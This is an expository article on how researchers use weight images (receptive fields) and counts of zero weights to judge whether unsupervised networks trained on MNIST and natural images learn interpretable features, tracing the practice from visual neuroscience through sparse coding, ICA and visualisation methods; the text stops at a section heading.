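# Receptive fields and zero weights as tests of whether unsupervised networks learn interpretable features

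## What are receptive fields and sparse weights in a network trained without labels?

An artificial neural network consists of simple computing units that pass numbers to one another along connections. Each connection has a weight, a number that multiplies whatever passes along it, and training adjusts these weights. In supervised training, every example has a label, such as the name of the digit in a picture, and the weights change to bring the network's output closer to that label. Unsupervised training uses examples without labels. The weights come to reflect regularities in the data that nobody specified beforehand, so a researcher must inspect the trained network to find out what it has learned.

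When a network takes images as input, researchers commonly draw a unit's incoming weights as a picture, called its receptive field (a term from neuroscience), and count how many weights are zero. They treat small patches that look like pen strokes and a high share of zeros as signs that the network has learned interpretable features. Researchers still use these pictures. *Explaining Machine Learning and Memorization with Statistical Mechanics* (2026), for example, has an appendix of weights learned without supervision from 6 by 6 patches of handwritten digits.

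### One digit and one hidden unit

Most of this work uses MNIST, a dataset of 70,000 handwritten digits, with 60,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. Each is a 28 by 28 pixel grey-scale image, and the digit fits in a 20 by 20 pixel box near the middle, which leaves a mostly blank margin.

The network receives an image of a handwritten 7 as a list of 784 numbers, from 0 for background to 1 for full ink. Nothing in the list marks which pixels are neighbours. If someone shuffled the pixels of every image in the same way, a fully connected network would learn just as well. So when the large weights of a unit in such a network form one connected patch, that patch comes from the statistics of handwriting, since the wiring contains no information about distance.

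A hidden unit sits between input and output. It has one weight per pixel, and its activity h is

h = f(b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w₇₈₄v₇₈₄)

where the v's are pixel values, the w's are weights, b is a constant called the bias and f is the activation function. A common choice for f is the sigmoid, which squeezes any sum into the range from 0 to 1. Another is the rectified linear function, which turns negative sums into zero and leaves positive ones alone. Suppose a unit has positive weights along a short horizontal band near the top of the image, negative weights just beneath the band, and weights near zero everywhere else. The bar of the 7 falls on the band, the sum is large and the unit is active. A plain upright 1 puts little ink there, and the unit stays close to its resting value.

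A layer contains hundreds or thousands of such units. Ravichandran, Lansner and Herman (2020), in *Brain-like approaches to unsupervised learning of hidden representations*, compared four unsupervised networks with 3,000 hidden units each. A layer of that size has about 2.35 million weights if every pixel is connected to every unit. The 3,000 activities that the 7 produces are its hidden representation.

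### Turning weights into a picture

Each of a unit's 784 weights belongs to one pixel, so the weights can be arranged in the layout of the image. Testolin, Piccolini and Suweis (2018), in *Deep learning systems as complex networks*, reshape them into a 28 by 28 square and colour it from black for the lowest weight to white for the highest. Ravichandran and colleagues use blue for the lowest value, white for zero and red for the highest. "Receptive field" usually means the resulting weight image, though some researchers use the term for the region of the input that a unit connects to.

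*From statistical inference to a differential learning rule for stochastic neural networks* (2018) describes the weight image as the unit's optimal stimulus. Among all inputs of a given magnitude, the one proportional to the weights gives the largest weighted sum. Ink cannot be negative, however, so the best input that can occur matches only the positive part of the weight image. The negative part shows where ink lowers the weighted sum.

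A weight image is localised if its large weights lie in one small, connected region, and stroke-like if that region also resembles a short piece of a pen line. It is a prototype if it resembles a whole training example or an average of several, such as a faint 3 that fills the frame. Tubiana and Monasson (2016) obtained stroke-like images from MNIST in *Emergence of Compositional Representations in Restricted Boltzmann Machines*. According to *Statistical Physics and Representations in Real and Artificial Neural Networks* (2017), independent component analysis, which looks for features that vary independently of one another, also produces strokes from MNIST.

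Speckle has large positive and negative weights scattered with no visible shape. Krotov and Hopfield (2018), in *Unsupervised Learning by Competing Hidden Units*, use the word for the features of a network trained with labels on small colour photographs. Unsupervised training also leaves some noisy units. In *From statistical inference to a differential learning rule for stochastic neural networks*, they were a small fraction of the layer, and most stopped becoming active because their thresholds rose. These categories don't cover every unit. Testolin and colleagues also found blurred blobs and, in the third layer of a deeper network, many "dead" units that all had the same picture.

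### How a network learns without labels

An autoencoder learns by copying its input. One set of weights turns the pixels into hidden activities, a second set turns those activities back into pixels, and training reduces the difference between the original and the copy. Training needs a constraint that makes copying difficult, or the hidden layer could pass the image through unchanged. Mozer's *Discovering Discrete Distributed Representations with Iterative Competitive Learning* describes an image compressor with fewer hidden units than inputs, whereas Ravichandran and colleagues use far more hidden units than pixels and penalize hidden activity.

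A restricted Boltzmann machine (RBM) learns which images are probable. Its pixels and hidden units switch on or off at random, with probabilities that depend on the weights between the two layers, so the network assigns a probability to every possible image (Hinton, 2010, *A Practical Guide to Training Restricted Boltzmann Machines*). Training makes the real images more probable. In the usual shortcut, a weight grows when its pixel and hidden unit are on together more often for real images than for the network's reconstructions of them, and shrinks when they are on together less often.

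In a competitive network, the hidden unit whose weights are closest to the input image wins. Only that unit becomes active, and its weights move a small step towards the image. Mozer notes that this rule moves each unit's weights to the centre of a cluster of similar inputs, which is why prototypes appear. The centre of a cluster of sevens, for example, looks like a 7. Krotov and Hopfield added a step that moves the weights of a high-ranking losing unit away from the image. Their weight images therefore contain strong negative regions. Among the 20 units they displayed, the weights ranged from −0.48 to 0.585, although no training image has a negative pixel.

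### Distributed and local representations

When only one unit wins, it represents the whole input, which is called a local representation. In a distributed representation, many units together represent each input, and each unit helps represent many inputs. *Representation Learning* (Bengio, Courville and Vincent, 2012) gives a counting argument for distributed representations. Ten units can distinguish only ten kinds of input if exactly one is active at a time, but up to 2¹⁰, or 1,024, if they switch on and off freely, because the same feature can be used in many combinations. In Tubiana and Monasson's RBM, a typical generated digit combines about 20 strongly active strokes, and different combinations produce variants of the digit that are not in the training set.

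The terms are easy to confuse, because a *localised* weight image usually goes with a *distributed* representation. Describing a digit takes many strokes at once because each covers only a small part of it, whereas a single prototype may be enough because it covers the whole digit. Ravichandran and colleagues interpret their weight images this way, taking localised fields that together span the image as characteristic of a distributed representation and prototypes as characteristic of a local one. Krotov and Hopfield, however, argue that their network represents data in a distributed way even though its weight images often resemble digits. They point to one unit whose activity is evidence for 7 and against 0, another that is active for both 4s and 5s, and the fact that classification depends on many units together.

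### Three things called sparse

*Weight sparsity* is the share of a layer's weights that are zero or negligibly small. *Activity sparsity* is the share of hidden units that are inactive for a given input. Tubiana and Monasson measured both in an RBM with 400 hidden units. After training, an average hidden unit had about 78 large weights out of 784, or a tenth, and about 240 of the 400 units were inactive in a typical generated digit. None of the trained weights was exactly zero, so the number of large weights was estimated with the participation ratio, a smooth measure of how many entries in a list are large.

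Sparse activity and sparse weights can occur separately. In a competitive network with 3,000 units and one winner, 2,999 units are inactive for each digit, yet the winner's weights may cover the entire figure. A unit with only a few positive weights in the middle of the frame, where many digits have ink, can be active for much of the dataset. The distinction matters when researchers cite general arguments for sparsity. Bengio and colleagues argue that only a few of the possible explanatory factors are relevant to any one observation, and they represent this with features that are often zero. Their argument supports sparse activity but does not by itself support sparse weights.

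*Fan-in* is the number of inputs to which a unit may connect, and the designer often fixes it. In *Biologically plausible deep learning*, Illing, Gerstner and Brea (2019) restricted each hidden unit to a patch of 10 by 10 pixels at a random position, so at least 684 of its 784 possible weights (87%) are zero before training starts. In one version of their network, the weights inside the patch are random and never change, so the layer has localised receptive fields and mostly zero weights without having learned anything.

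An intermediate case is BCPNN, the Bayesian Confidence Propagation Neural Network, which learns its connections. In the version that Ravichandran and colleagues trained, the designers set the density of connections at 8%, which largely fixed the number of zero weights. The learning procedure determined their positions by dropping uninformative connections and activating more informative ones. A later model in the same family also has sparse activity. In *Spiking neural networks with Hebbian plasticity for unsupervised representation learning* (2023), typically one unit in each module fires rapidly for a given digit while the rest fire at low rates, and rewiring turns random connections into local receptive fields.

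Zero weights can also come from the data. Krotov and Hopfield's network has weights of zero around the edge of the image, where MNIST digits almost never have ink. Those zeros result from how the dataset centres its digits and carry no information about strokes.

### The linear readout

Pictures of receptive fields and counts of zero weights don't show whether the hidden activities are useful. To measure that, researchers freeze the hidden weights, run labelled images through the layer and train a simple classifier on the resulting activities. In Ravichandran and colleagues' comparison, this classifier is a linear readout with ten outputs, one per digit. Each output is a weighted sum of the 3,000 hidden activities, and the digit with the largest sum is the prediction. Labels affect only the readout's weights, so a high score means that the unsupervised layer had already represented the digits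 in a way that weighted sums can separate.

The baseline for this score is a readout trained directly on the raw pixels, with no hidden layer, which classifies 91.9% of the test images correctly in Illing and colleagues' experiments. A hidden layer can therefore improve on this by at most about eight percentage points. With 10,000 test images, a difference of a tenth of a point is ten images.

A readout also measures only one kind of usefulness. Ravichandran and colleagues state their assumption that a representation is useful to the extent that it separates the classes. A layer that preserves the slant and thickness of the handwriting may score no higher for it, though both would matter for reconstructing the image.

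### The two tests and what people infer from them

The receptive-field test is to draw each unit's weights as an image and look for localised, stroke-like patterns. The zero-weight test is to measure weight sparsity and treat a high value as favourable. The reasoning behind both is roughly that handwritten digits are made of strokes, and a unit whose few large weights trace one stroke responds to that stroke and little else. By this reasoning, a layer of such units has found the parts that make up its data, and a description in terms of parts should be efficient and easy to follow.

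That chain joins three separate claims. The first is that the features look meaningful, which is a judgement made by the person viewing the pictures. The second is that the representation is useful, which must be tested with a readout or some other task. The third is that a person can understand the network well enough to explain or predict what it does with a new input.

An interpretable representation is not always the most useful one. The meaning of a single pixel value is clear, yet raw pixels make a weaker basis for classification than the hidden layers with which researchers compare them. By contrast, *Symbolic, Distributed and Distributional Representations for Natural Language Processing* (2017) classes autoencoder codes as decodable, since the network can recover the input from them, but not as interpretable by humans. The hope for readable units is also in some tension with the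 preference for distributed representations, which *Empirical Evaluation and Theoretical Analysis for Representation Learning* (2022) characterises as ones whose individual elements lack a clear meaning.

A network can also be hard to understand even when its weights form recognisable pictures. Testolin and colleagues found small strokes and blobs in the first layer of their digit network and more complex shapes in higher layers. They grouped units with similar weight images and studied how the groups were connected. They found some correlations but concluded that the analysis hardly explained how the network works, and they cautioned that a receptive field may not always have a clear interpretation.

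## Why did localised features come to count as a sign of success?

The expectation that a good feature is small and localised comes from the physiology of vision. In 1938 Hartline introduced the concept of a receptive field, the area of the retina where light changes the firing of a particular retinal cell. Hubel and Wiesel (1959) mapped such areas for cells in the visual cortex in *Receptive Fields of Single Neurones in the Cat's Striate Cortex*. Modellers later compared their networks' features with receptive fields of this kind.

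### Cells in the cat's cortex

Hubel and Wiesel shone small spots of light on the retinas of anaesthetised cats while they recorded from single cortical cells. A spot made the cell fire faster in some places and suppressed firing in others, where the cell often fired a burst when the light went off. They recorded from several hundred cells and studied 45 in detail, for two to nine hours each. The receptive fields of retinal cells were known to have a round centre surrounded by a ring where light had the opposite effect, but those of many cortical cells had long regions lying side by side. One had a vertical strip, about one degree wide and four degrees long, where light suppressed firing, and an area on each side where light increased it.

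The shape of a cell's receptive field explained which stimuli the cell responded to. A cell with a vertical excitatory strip responded strongly to a vertical slit of light, which covered only that strip. It did not respond to a horizontal slit through the same point, because that slit covered a small part of the strip and larger parts of the inhibitory areas on either side, so the effects cancelled. A hidden unit responds to the bar of a 7 through the same adding up of excitation and inhibition.

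These maps recorded cells' responses but did not show the connections that produced them. Some cells responded too weakly to be mapped with small spots, so Hubel and Wiesel varied the size, shape and orientation of the light until they found a stimulus that worked. In an artificial network, a modeller can plot the weights directly.

### Efficient coding

A map of a receptive field doesn't explain why a cell has that field. Barlow (1961), in *Possible Principles Underlying the Transformations of Sensory Messages*, compared the problem to studying a bird's wing without knowing that birds fly. He discussed several possible functions of the relays in a sensory pathway, and gave most space to the idea that they recode messages to reduce redundancy while losing little information.

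Redundancy here is the unused fraction of a channel's capacity. If messages carry H bits on average and last T seconds, and the channel can carry at most C bits per second, the redundancy is 1 − H/(CT). For example, messages that average 40 bits in a slot that could hold 100 have a redundancy of 60%. Images are highly redundant because neighbouring points usually have similar brightness, so reporting every point separately repeats much of the same information.

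Barlow offered this as an idea to guide research, not as a detailed account of mechanism. In *Single Units and Sensation* (1972), he later proposed that the sensory system represents the stimulus as completely as possible with the minimum number of active neurons, which is closer to something a learning algorithm could pursue. This principle requires sparse activity but does not require sparse weights.

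### A sparse code for natural images

By the 1990s, the receptive fields of simple cells, the cortical cells with separate excitatory and inhibitory regions, were usually described as localised, oriented and bandpass (responding best to detail of a certain fineness). Several groups had tried to obtain such fields by training unsupervised networks on photographs, but none had produced a full set with all three properties. In 1996, Olshausen and Field's *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code* reported a full set, learned by an algorithm whose cost function favoured having few active units.

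They described a patch of an image as a sum of basis functions:

I(x, y) = Σᵢ aᵢφᵢ(x, y)

Each basis function φᵢ is a small picture, and the coefficient aᵢ is the amount of that picture in the patch. The basis functions are the same for all patches, while the coefficients differ from one patch to the next. Training minimises

E = Σₓ,ᵧ [I(x, y) − Σᵢ aᵢφᵢ(x, y)]² + λ Σᵢ S(aᵢ/σ)

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared difference between the patch and its copy. The second is a penalty on the activities, where λ sets its importance and σ is a scaling constant. For S, Olshausen and Field tried |x|, log(1 + x²) and −exp(−x²), with similar results. For the same total squared activity, all three give a smaller penalty when the activity is concentrated in a few coefficients than when it is spread out. With log(1 + x²), for example, the penalty is 2 log 2, or about 1.39, for two coefficients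 of 1, but log 3, or about 1.10, for a single coefficient of √2.

The algorithm alternates between two steps. For each patch, it holds the basis functions fixed and finds the coefficients that minimise E. It then moves each basis function slightly towards the part of the patch that the reconstruction missed, in proportion to that function's coefficient, averaged over many patches. Larger basis functions with smaller coefficients would reduce the penalty without changing the reconstruction, so Olshausen and Field adjusted the functions' lengths to keep the variance of every coefficient equal.

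The model was trained on ten photographs of natural surroundings in the American northwest, each 512 by 512 pixels. A filter first whitened the images, which strengthened fine detail relative to coarse detail, and removed the finest detail. The model then learned 192 basis functions from 16 by 16 pixel patches of these images, starting from random values and taking about 400,000 presentations. The great majority of the functions were localised and oriented, and together they covered a range of positions, orientations and scales. Only the functions for the coarsest detail were not localised.

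Besides inspecting the basis functions by eye, Olshausen and Field mapped each coefficient's response with single spots, much as physiologists do, and obtained fields very similar to the basis functions. The average bandwidth was 1.1 octaves, compared with about 1.5 for simple cells, and the average length-to-width ratio was 1.3, compared with about 2. They also measured the code's sparseness separately from its similarity to cortex. Training lowered the entropy of the coefficients from 4.6 to 4.0 bits, with a reconstruction error of 10% of the image variance.

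The cost function does not favour small basis functions. Its penalty applies to the coefficients, so a basis function that fills the whole patch is penalised no more than one that fills a corner. In control experiments, Olshausen and Field ran the algorithm on artificial images. It recovered single pixels when the images were built from a few active pixels, and gratings, which are striped patterns covering the whole frame, when the images were built from a few gratings. Sparse coding therefore finds localised features where the data have localised structure. Olshausen and Field considered the result unsurprising because natural images contain localised, oriented structures.

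### Why principal components failed

Principal component analysis was the obvious earlier candidate for an efficient code. It finds perpendicular directions that capture as much of the variance in the data as possible, and its coefficients are uncorrelated. On 8 by 8 patches of natural scenes, it gives 64 components that look like waves extending across the patch. The first few have an orientation, but Olshausen and Field obtained identical-looking components from noise with the same strength at each spatial frequency as natural images, so the orientation did not come from edges in the photographs.

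Principal components depend only on correlations between pairs of pixels. These correlations determine how much of each frequency an image contains, but not how the waves line up. An edge is a place where many waves of different frequencies line up, so a method that uses only pairwise correlations cannot detect the structure that makes edges visible. *The "Independent Components" of Natural Scenes are Edge Filters* (Bell and Sejnowski, 1997) points out that an image looks like noise without this alignment, but is still recognisable when all its frequencies are made equally strong.

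Olshausen and Field concluded that two objectives, preserving information and keeping the representation sparse, were sufficient to account for the main spatial properties of simple cells. This claim about cortex supports a theory of what simple cells do if the theory's other predictions hold, but other objectives might produce the same outcome. Olshausen and Field noted that several existing algorithms based on similar principles seemed able to produce similar results.

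### Independent components

Bell and Sejnowski obtained similar filters with a different objective. They assumed that each patch x is a mixture of independent causes s, so that x = As, and looked for a matrix W that recovers the causes through u = Wx. Each row of W is a filter that measures one cause, and each column of A is the image that cause adds to the patch. Training maximised the joint entropy of the outputs after they passed through a sigmoid. When the causes are usually near zero and occasionally large, this tends to make the outputs statistically independent.

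Independence is a much stronger condition than a lack of correlation. Bell and Sejnowski showed that many different matrices remove the correlations from the same images. Principal component analysis gives filters that are waves across the whole patch, while a symmetrical whitening matrix gives filters centred on a single pixel. Independent component analysis finds another such matrix. Trained on 17,595 patches from four photographs of trees, leaves and similar scenes, it produced 144 filters that were localised and mostly oriented. Their outputs had an average kurtosis of 10.04, compared with 3.74 for principal components. Kurtosis is zero for a bell curve and higher for distributions with a sharper peak and longer tails, so the independent components also gave a sparser code.

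Bell and Sejnowski took the filters as support for Barlow's view that simple cells could be interpreted as reducing redundancy. They did not claim that cortex literally uses their learning rule, since each weight change required information from other parts of the output layer. The size of the gain in coding efficiency was also uncertain, and Eichhorn, Sinz and Bethge (2009) later treated it as something to measure separately in *Natural Image Coding in V1*.

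The experiment also showed that preprocessing the images can affect whether the learned features are localised. On Bell and Sejnowski's own photographs, the algorithm learned localised filters, but its basis functions were not localised and looked like edges running through the patch. On Olshausen's images, which had already been whitened and smoothed, the same algorithm learned localised basis functions at several scales. Bell and Sejnowski attributed part of this difference to preprocessing.

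### Baddeley's objection and the measured cells

Baddeley had raised a related doubt in 1996, questioning whether it was worth searching for filters with "interesting" output distributions. Baddeley argued in part that an algorithm that maximises kurtosis will produce filters two pixels wide. Such a filter would be narrow because of the objective and the pixel grid, so its resemblance to a cortical cell would be weak evidence about vision. Bell and Sejnowski accepted that their results partly supported this claim, since very thin edge detectors dominated their filters, but they thought it debatable whether such filters were unlike real cells.

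The best available reply was to compare the distributions of filter properties with recordings, instead of judging a few attractive examples. In 1998 van Hateren and van der Schaaf did this in *Independent component filters of natural images compared with simple cells*, using 4,212 calibrated photographs and published measurements from macaque monkeys. They typically used 120,000 patches of 18 by 18 pixels per run. For each filter they measured the range of frequencies and orientations it responded to, its length, its length-to-width ratio, and the frequency it responded to most.

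| Property | Do the distributions for filters and cells agree? |
|---|---|
| Spatial frequency bandwidth | Yes, no significant difference (p > 0.26) |
| Orientation bandwidth | Yes, no significant difference (p > 0.18) |
| Length | Yes in shape, after rescaling (p > 0.68) |
| Ratio of length to width | Yes, no significant difference (p > 0.47) |
| Preferred spatial frequency | No, strong mismatch |

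The four matches are evidence against the suggestion that the resemblance depended only on a few well-chosen pictures, but they are somewhat lenient tests. Van Hateren and van der Schaaf used the spread between different sets of photographs as their margin of error, and this spread was wide. Photographs of a reedy waterside and of the inside of a wood gave noticeably different filters. They also had no absolute scale for length and shifted the filters' curve to fit the cells' curve, so they tested only the curve's shape.

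The mismatch in preferred frequency is what one would expect from Baddeley's argument. The filters' preferred frequencies clustered near the highest that the pixel grid allowed, while those of real cells covered a much wider range. The grid also affected orientation, since an excess of horizontal and vertical filters persisted even when van Hateren and van der Schaaf rotated every patch by a random angle, which removes any preferred direction from the data. When they did not first reduce the number of dimensions, about 30% of the filters had no orientation and covered only a few pixels. They regarded these filters as sampling artefacts and left them out of the comparison.

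They considered Baddeley's explanation for the frequency mismatch but thought it more likely that the model needed to include time. In their preliminary analysis of video, filters for coarse detail were abundant and were associated with faster movement. Ringach later found important structural differences between macaque receptive fields and independent components, as *Ideal Binocular Disparity Detectors Learned Using Independent Subspace Analysis* reports.

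### From edges to parts

Until then, researchers had judged learned features by their resemblance to the receptive fields of cells. Non-negative matrix factorisation, which Daniel Lee and Sebastian Seung presented in 1999, added a second standard, resemblance to the parts of an object. The method arranges a set of images as the columns of a matrix V and looks for two smaller matrices, W and H, such that V ≈ WH. The columns of W are basis images, and H specifies how much of each to use in each image. All entries must be zero or positive. Training starts from positive values and repeatedly multiplies each entry by a positive factor, so no entry can change sign.

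Lee and Seung compared three methods on 2,429 face images of 19 by 19 pixels, using 49 basis images per method. Vector quantisation, which describes each face by a single basis image as a winner-take-all network does, produced whole prototypical faces. Principal components produced ghostly whole faces that add and subtract in complicated ways. Non-negative factorisation produced localised pieces, including several versions of mouths and noses. Lee and Seung's explanation was that this last method can only add basis images, so none can remove what another puts in the wrong place, and small pieces that are right wherever they appear are therefore safer.

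Many entries of both W (the basis images) and H (their activities) were exactly zero, and Lee and Seung considered sparseness in both crucial for a parts-based representation. Olshausen and Field had asked only for sparse activities. In Lee and Seung's work, many zero pixels in a basis image also counted in themselves as a sign that the model had found a part, which is close to the later practice of counting zero weights.

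Lee and Seung's claim to have learned parts rested on how well the pictures matched people's intuitive idea of the parts of a face. They did not expect the method to find parts in every dataset, such as images of objects seen from very different viewpoints, and they left the conditions under which a decomposition into parts is unique to later work. They also noted that independent component analysis, applied so as to make the encodings independent, gave whole-face images on the same data, although the same objective had produced localised edges from landscapes. Parts of a face tend to occur together, which conflicts with the assumption of independence.

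### Strokes as evidence

Work on handwritten digits drew on both standards. *Efficient Learning of Sparse Representations with an Energy-Based Model* (Ranzato et al., 2006) trained an encoder and a decoder with a sparse code between them. For each input, the algorithm finds a code that gives a good reconstruction and is close to the encoder's prediction, then adjusts the encoder and decoder. From handwritten numerals it learned what Ranzato et al. called "stroke detectors", and from patches of natural images it learned filters like those of simple cells. *Efficient Learning of Sparse Overcomplete Representations with an Energy-Based Model* (Ranzato, Poultney and colleagues, 2006), a set of slides for a summer school in Toronto, listed a more "meaningful" interpretation among the reasons for extracting features and gave the example of the parts that non-negative factorisation finds in faces.

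Calling a feature a "stroke detector" turns a description of its picture into a claim about its function. Ranzato et al. also had other evidence that the features were useful. They used the method to set the initial weights in the first layer of a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters all over an image, and obtained an error rate on MNIST slightly below the best reported at the time. But that error rate measures the entire network, so the contribution of the features' stroke-like appearance cannot be separated from it. Vincent and colleagues soon added denoising autoencoders, which learn to restore a clean image from a damaged one, and their evidence also included pictures of features that looked like pen strokes.

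Lee, Ekanadham and Ng (2007), in *Sparse deep belief net model for visual area V2*, obtained strokes from a restricted Boltzmann machine. A deep belief network is a stack of such machines, in which the hidden activities of one serve as the data for the next. Ordinary RBMs tend to have many active units, so Lee and colleagues added a penalty

λ Σⱼ (p − q̄ⱼ)²

where q̄ⱼ is the average activity of hidden unit j over the training set and p is a low target, such as 0.02. In practice they used the penalty to adjust only the biases. The pressure towards sparseness never acted on the weights directly, and any effect on the weight images came through the change in which units were active.

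When Lee and colleagues trained 200 hidden units on MNIST digits, many of the weight images roughly resembled strokes. They had first compressed the digits to 69 principal components and whitened them, but they reported similar results without whitening, which partly answers the worry about preprocessing here. They inferred only that the new algorithm was behaving as expected, since the strokes were consistent with what other sparse methods had found on the same digits. Edge filters could be checked against independent evidence such as macaque recordings, which contradicted a model of simple cells on preferred frequency, but strokes could be checked only against the viewer's idea of how people write digits.

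In their main experiment, Lee and colleagues trained networks on natural images and compared the second layer with recordings from V2, the cortical area that receives input from the primary visual cortex. Other researchers had usually found diffuse weight images when they trained ordinary RBMs on such data, but here long training with the right settings could sometimes produce oriented edges without the sparsity penalty. These edges were a poor guide to what the next layer would learn, because a second layer built on such a network still encoded few corners. Only 2% of its units responded most strongly to angles between 60 and 120 degrees, compared with 17% in the sparse network and 22% of the recorded cells.

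The second layer of the sparse network also had mostly very small weights, with a few strongly positive or negative ones. When Lee and colleagues trained that layer with binary inputs instead of real-valued ones, the weights became less sparse, but the other results were very similar.

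## How are receptive fields drawn and zero weights counted?

Neither test has a standard procedure. To draw weight images, a researcher must choose the colour scale, the units to show and, in some networks, which of two sets of weights to draw. To count zeros, the researcher must decide how small a weight must be to count as zero. These choices can change a test's result even when the network stays the same.

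### Drawing a unit in the first layer

For MNIST digits, the researcher simply arranges a unit's weights in the layout of the pixels, but some inputs take more work. Krotov and Hopfield also trained a network on colour photographs of 32 by 32 pixels. Each pixel has three values, so each unit has 3,072 weights, and a drawing has to combine three weights into the colour of one pixel. Lee, Ekanadham and Ng compressed their digits to 69 principal components, which left 69 weights per unit. To draw these weights as a picture, the researcher corrects for any whitening and then adds up the 69 component images, each multiplied by its weight.

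Each weight then gets a colour. *The weights learned by the 100 hidden units* shows a network that reconstructs handwritten 2s, with white for positive weights and black for negative ones. *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network* (Erhan, Bengio and colleagues, 2009) uses the same colours, with grey for zero. Krotov and Hopfield use white for zero, red for positive and blue for negative.

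If a grey scale runs from a unit's lowest weight to its highest, the shade of zero varies between units. Zero is dark grey when the weights run from −0.2 to 0.8, but light grey when they run from −0.8 to 0.2. Fixing the colour of zero avoids this problem, but the scale can still distort the relative strength of positive and negative weights. The scale that Ravichandran and colleagues use gives full colour to both the lowest and the highest weight, so if these are −0.1 and 1, the negative regions look ten times as strong as they are.

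The researcher also decides whether all units share one scale. Suppose the largest weight is 1 in one unit and 0.02 in another. Separate scales are better for judging shape, but they give the two pictures the same contrast. If the weaker unit's weights have hardly changed from their random starting values, its noise looks as strong as the other unit's stroke. With a shared scale, the weaker unit looks blank, which makes it easier to judge how much of the layer is in use.

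Ravichandran and colleagues scaled the colours separately for each network, so the same shade can represent different weights in different networks. They showed the actual weights in a histogram with a logarithmic vertical axis, which makes rare large weights visible but also makes the peak at zero look smaller. If the axis starts at a count of one, a bar holding 1% of a layer's 2.35 million weights is about 70% as tall as a bar holding 90%.

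A layer of 3,000 units is too large to print, so most figures show a sample. Krotov and Hopfield showed 20 of their 2,000 units, chosen at random, and Ravichandran and colleagues showed 60 of 3,000 for each of three networks. For BCPNN, whose hidden units come in modules of 100, they chose modules at random and then nine random units from each.

A random sample lets a reader estimate roughly how common a type of unit is. If 5% of the units in a layer are noisy, a sample of 20 has a 36% chance of containing none of them, and a sample of 60 has a 5% chance. Even if a sample of 20 contains no noisy units, almost 14% of the layer could be noisy at the usual 95% confidence level. A hand-picked figure doesn't allow such an estimate, because even if only 5% of a 3,000-unit layer were stroke-like, those 150 units would be more than enough to fill a figure with 60 places.

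A researcher can draw an autoencoder's hidden unit from its incoming (encoder) weights, which determine which pixels drive the unit, or from its outgoing (decoder) weights, which determine what the unit adds to the reconstructed image. RBMs and the denoising autoencoders that Erhan and colleagues trained use the same weights for both purposes, but the autoencoder in Ravichandran and colleagues' comparison has two separate sets.

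The two pictures can differ even when the network has learned its data perfectly. For example, two causes might produce images of two pixels. The first cause puts ink on the left pixel only, and the second puts equal ink on both. To measure the first cause, a unit must subtract the right pixel from the left, so its incoming weights are (1, −1). Its outgoing weights are (1, 0), because the cause adds ink only to the left pixel. The incoming picture therefore has a negative weight at a pixel the cause doesn't affect. In a larger example, Bell and Sejnowski's network learned localised filters from photographs, but its basis functions extended across the whole patch.

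### Drawing a unit in a deeper layer

A unit in the second hidden layer has one weight for each first-layer unit and none for the pixels, so its weights can't be drawn directly as an image. One solution is to draw a weighted sum of the first-layer weight images, with each image multiplied by the weight that connects its unit to the second-layer unit. Lee, Ekanadham and Ng drew their second layer this way, using only the strongest connections.

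Erhan and colleagues call the method simple and efficient but describe three drawbacks. There is no clear rule for how many first-layer images to include (they chose 100 by eye). Leaving out the rest can give a misleading picture. The sum also ignores the activation function between the layers, which may be an important part of what the network computes.

Their alternative, activation maximisation, searches for the input that drives a unit most strongly:

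x* = arg max h(x), subject to ‖x‖ = ρ

Here x is an image, h(x) is the unit's total input including its bias, and ρ fixes the image's overall magnitude. The search starts from an image whose pixels have random values between 0 and 1. At each step, the program calculates how a small change in each pixel would affect h(x), adjusts all the pixels slightly to raise it, and rescales the image to the average magnitude of the training examples. It stops when h(x) no longer rises much. Erhan and colleagues ran this search from nine random starting images for each unit and kept the result with the highest activation.

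In the first layer, the optimal stimulus is proportional to the weights, so activation maximisation reproduces the ordinary weight image. It also produces images for units in layers where the weights cannot be drawn this way. Without the limit on magnitude, a first-layer unit has no maximum, because doubling every pixel of an image with a positive weighted sum doubles that sum. The survey *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (2019) omits this limit when it states the problem.

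The method is also related to the weighted sum. Let vₖ be the weight from first-layer unit k to the second-layer unit, and let sₖ be the sigmoid activity of unit k. The search moves the pixels in the direction of a sum of the first-layer weight images, each multiplied by vₖsₖ(1 − sₖ). The factor sₖ(1 − sₖ) is 0.25 when sₖ is 0.5 and close to zero when sₖ is near 0 or 1. The search therefore moves in the direction of the ordinary weighted sum while all the first-layer units have activities near 0.5, and departs from that direction as some activities approach 0 or 1.

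Erhan and colleagues tried the method on a deep belief network and a stack of denoising autoencoders, each with three hidden layers. They used training data of 2.5 million digits, many artificially deformed, and 100,000 patches of natural images. Most random starts led to roughly the same picture. This surprised them because a third-layer unit's activity is a complicated function of the pixels and could have many separate peaks. Some third-layer pictures from the digit networks looked like imitation digits. The researchers also fed each unit's picture to the other units and found that the pictures were mostly specific to their own units. On larger image patches (20 by 20 pixels), the search no longer settled on a single result.

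Erhan and colleagues let the pixel values in these pictures go outside the range from 0 to 1, because keeping them inside it gave worse results. The pictures therefore could not appear in the network's data. Later researchers wanted pictures that people could recognise. *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (2015) adds several forms of regularisation, which steer the search away from some kinds of image, and reports clearer and more interpretable results. Regularisation is another drawing choice, and part of a picture's natural look may come from it.

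A researcher can check the search itself. In *Hebbian Deep Learning Without Feedback*, Journé, Garcia Rodriguez and colleagues (2022) trained networks of up to five hidden layers with a local rule, which changes each weight according to the activity of the two units it connects. To check their pictures, they confirmed that the search had run long enough, that its results in the first layer matched the actual weights, that units responded strongly to their own pictures, and that other starting images led to the same result.

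Another method is to show the real inputs that activate a unit most, rather than artificial images. Journé and colleagues displayed the photographs and patches that most strongly activated five random units from the first and fourth layers. The first-layer units responded to small patches with simple features, and the fourth-layer units to larger patches and specific types of object. They made the same figure for an untrained network, which is a useful control because even untrained units have some inputs that activate them most.

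Averaging a unit's top inputs gives a single picture, but it shows whatever those inputs have in common, including features that don't affect the unit. If a unit responds only to the bar of a 7, most of its top images will be sevens, and their average will also show the stem. For a unit whose activity is a plain weighted sum, the average of all inputs weighted by activity equals the weight image multiplied by the matrix of pixel correlations, so it is a faithful copy of the weight image only if the pixels are uncorrelated and equally variable. Erhan and colleagues also point out that it is hard to know how many top images to keep, how to combine them, and which part of each image mattered.

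They saw a similar effect when they held one second-layer unit on and let the deep belief network generate images. The average image almost always looked like one digit or two overlaid digits. Activation maximisation on the same layer gave images that looked more like parts, and weighted sums seemed to find only some pieces of those parts. A researcher sorting these units into strokes and prototypes could get different counts depending on the drawing method.

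### Five ways to count

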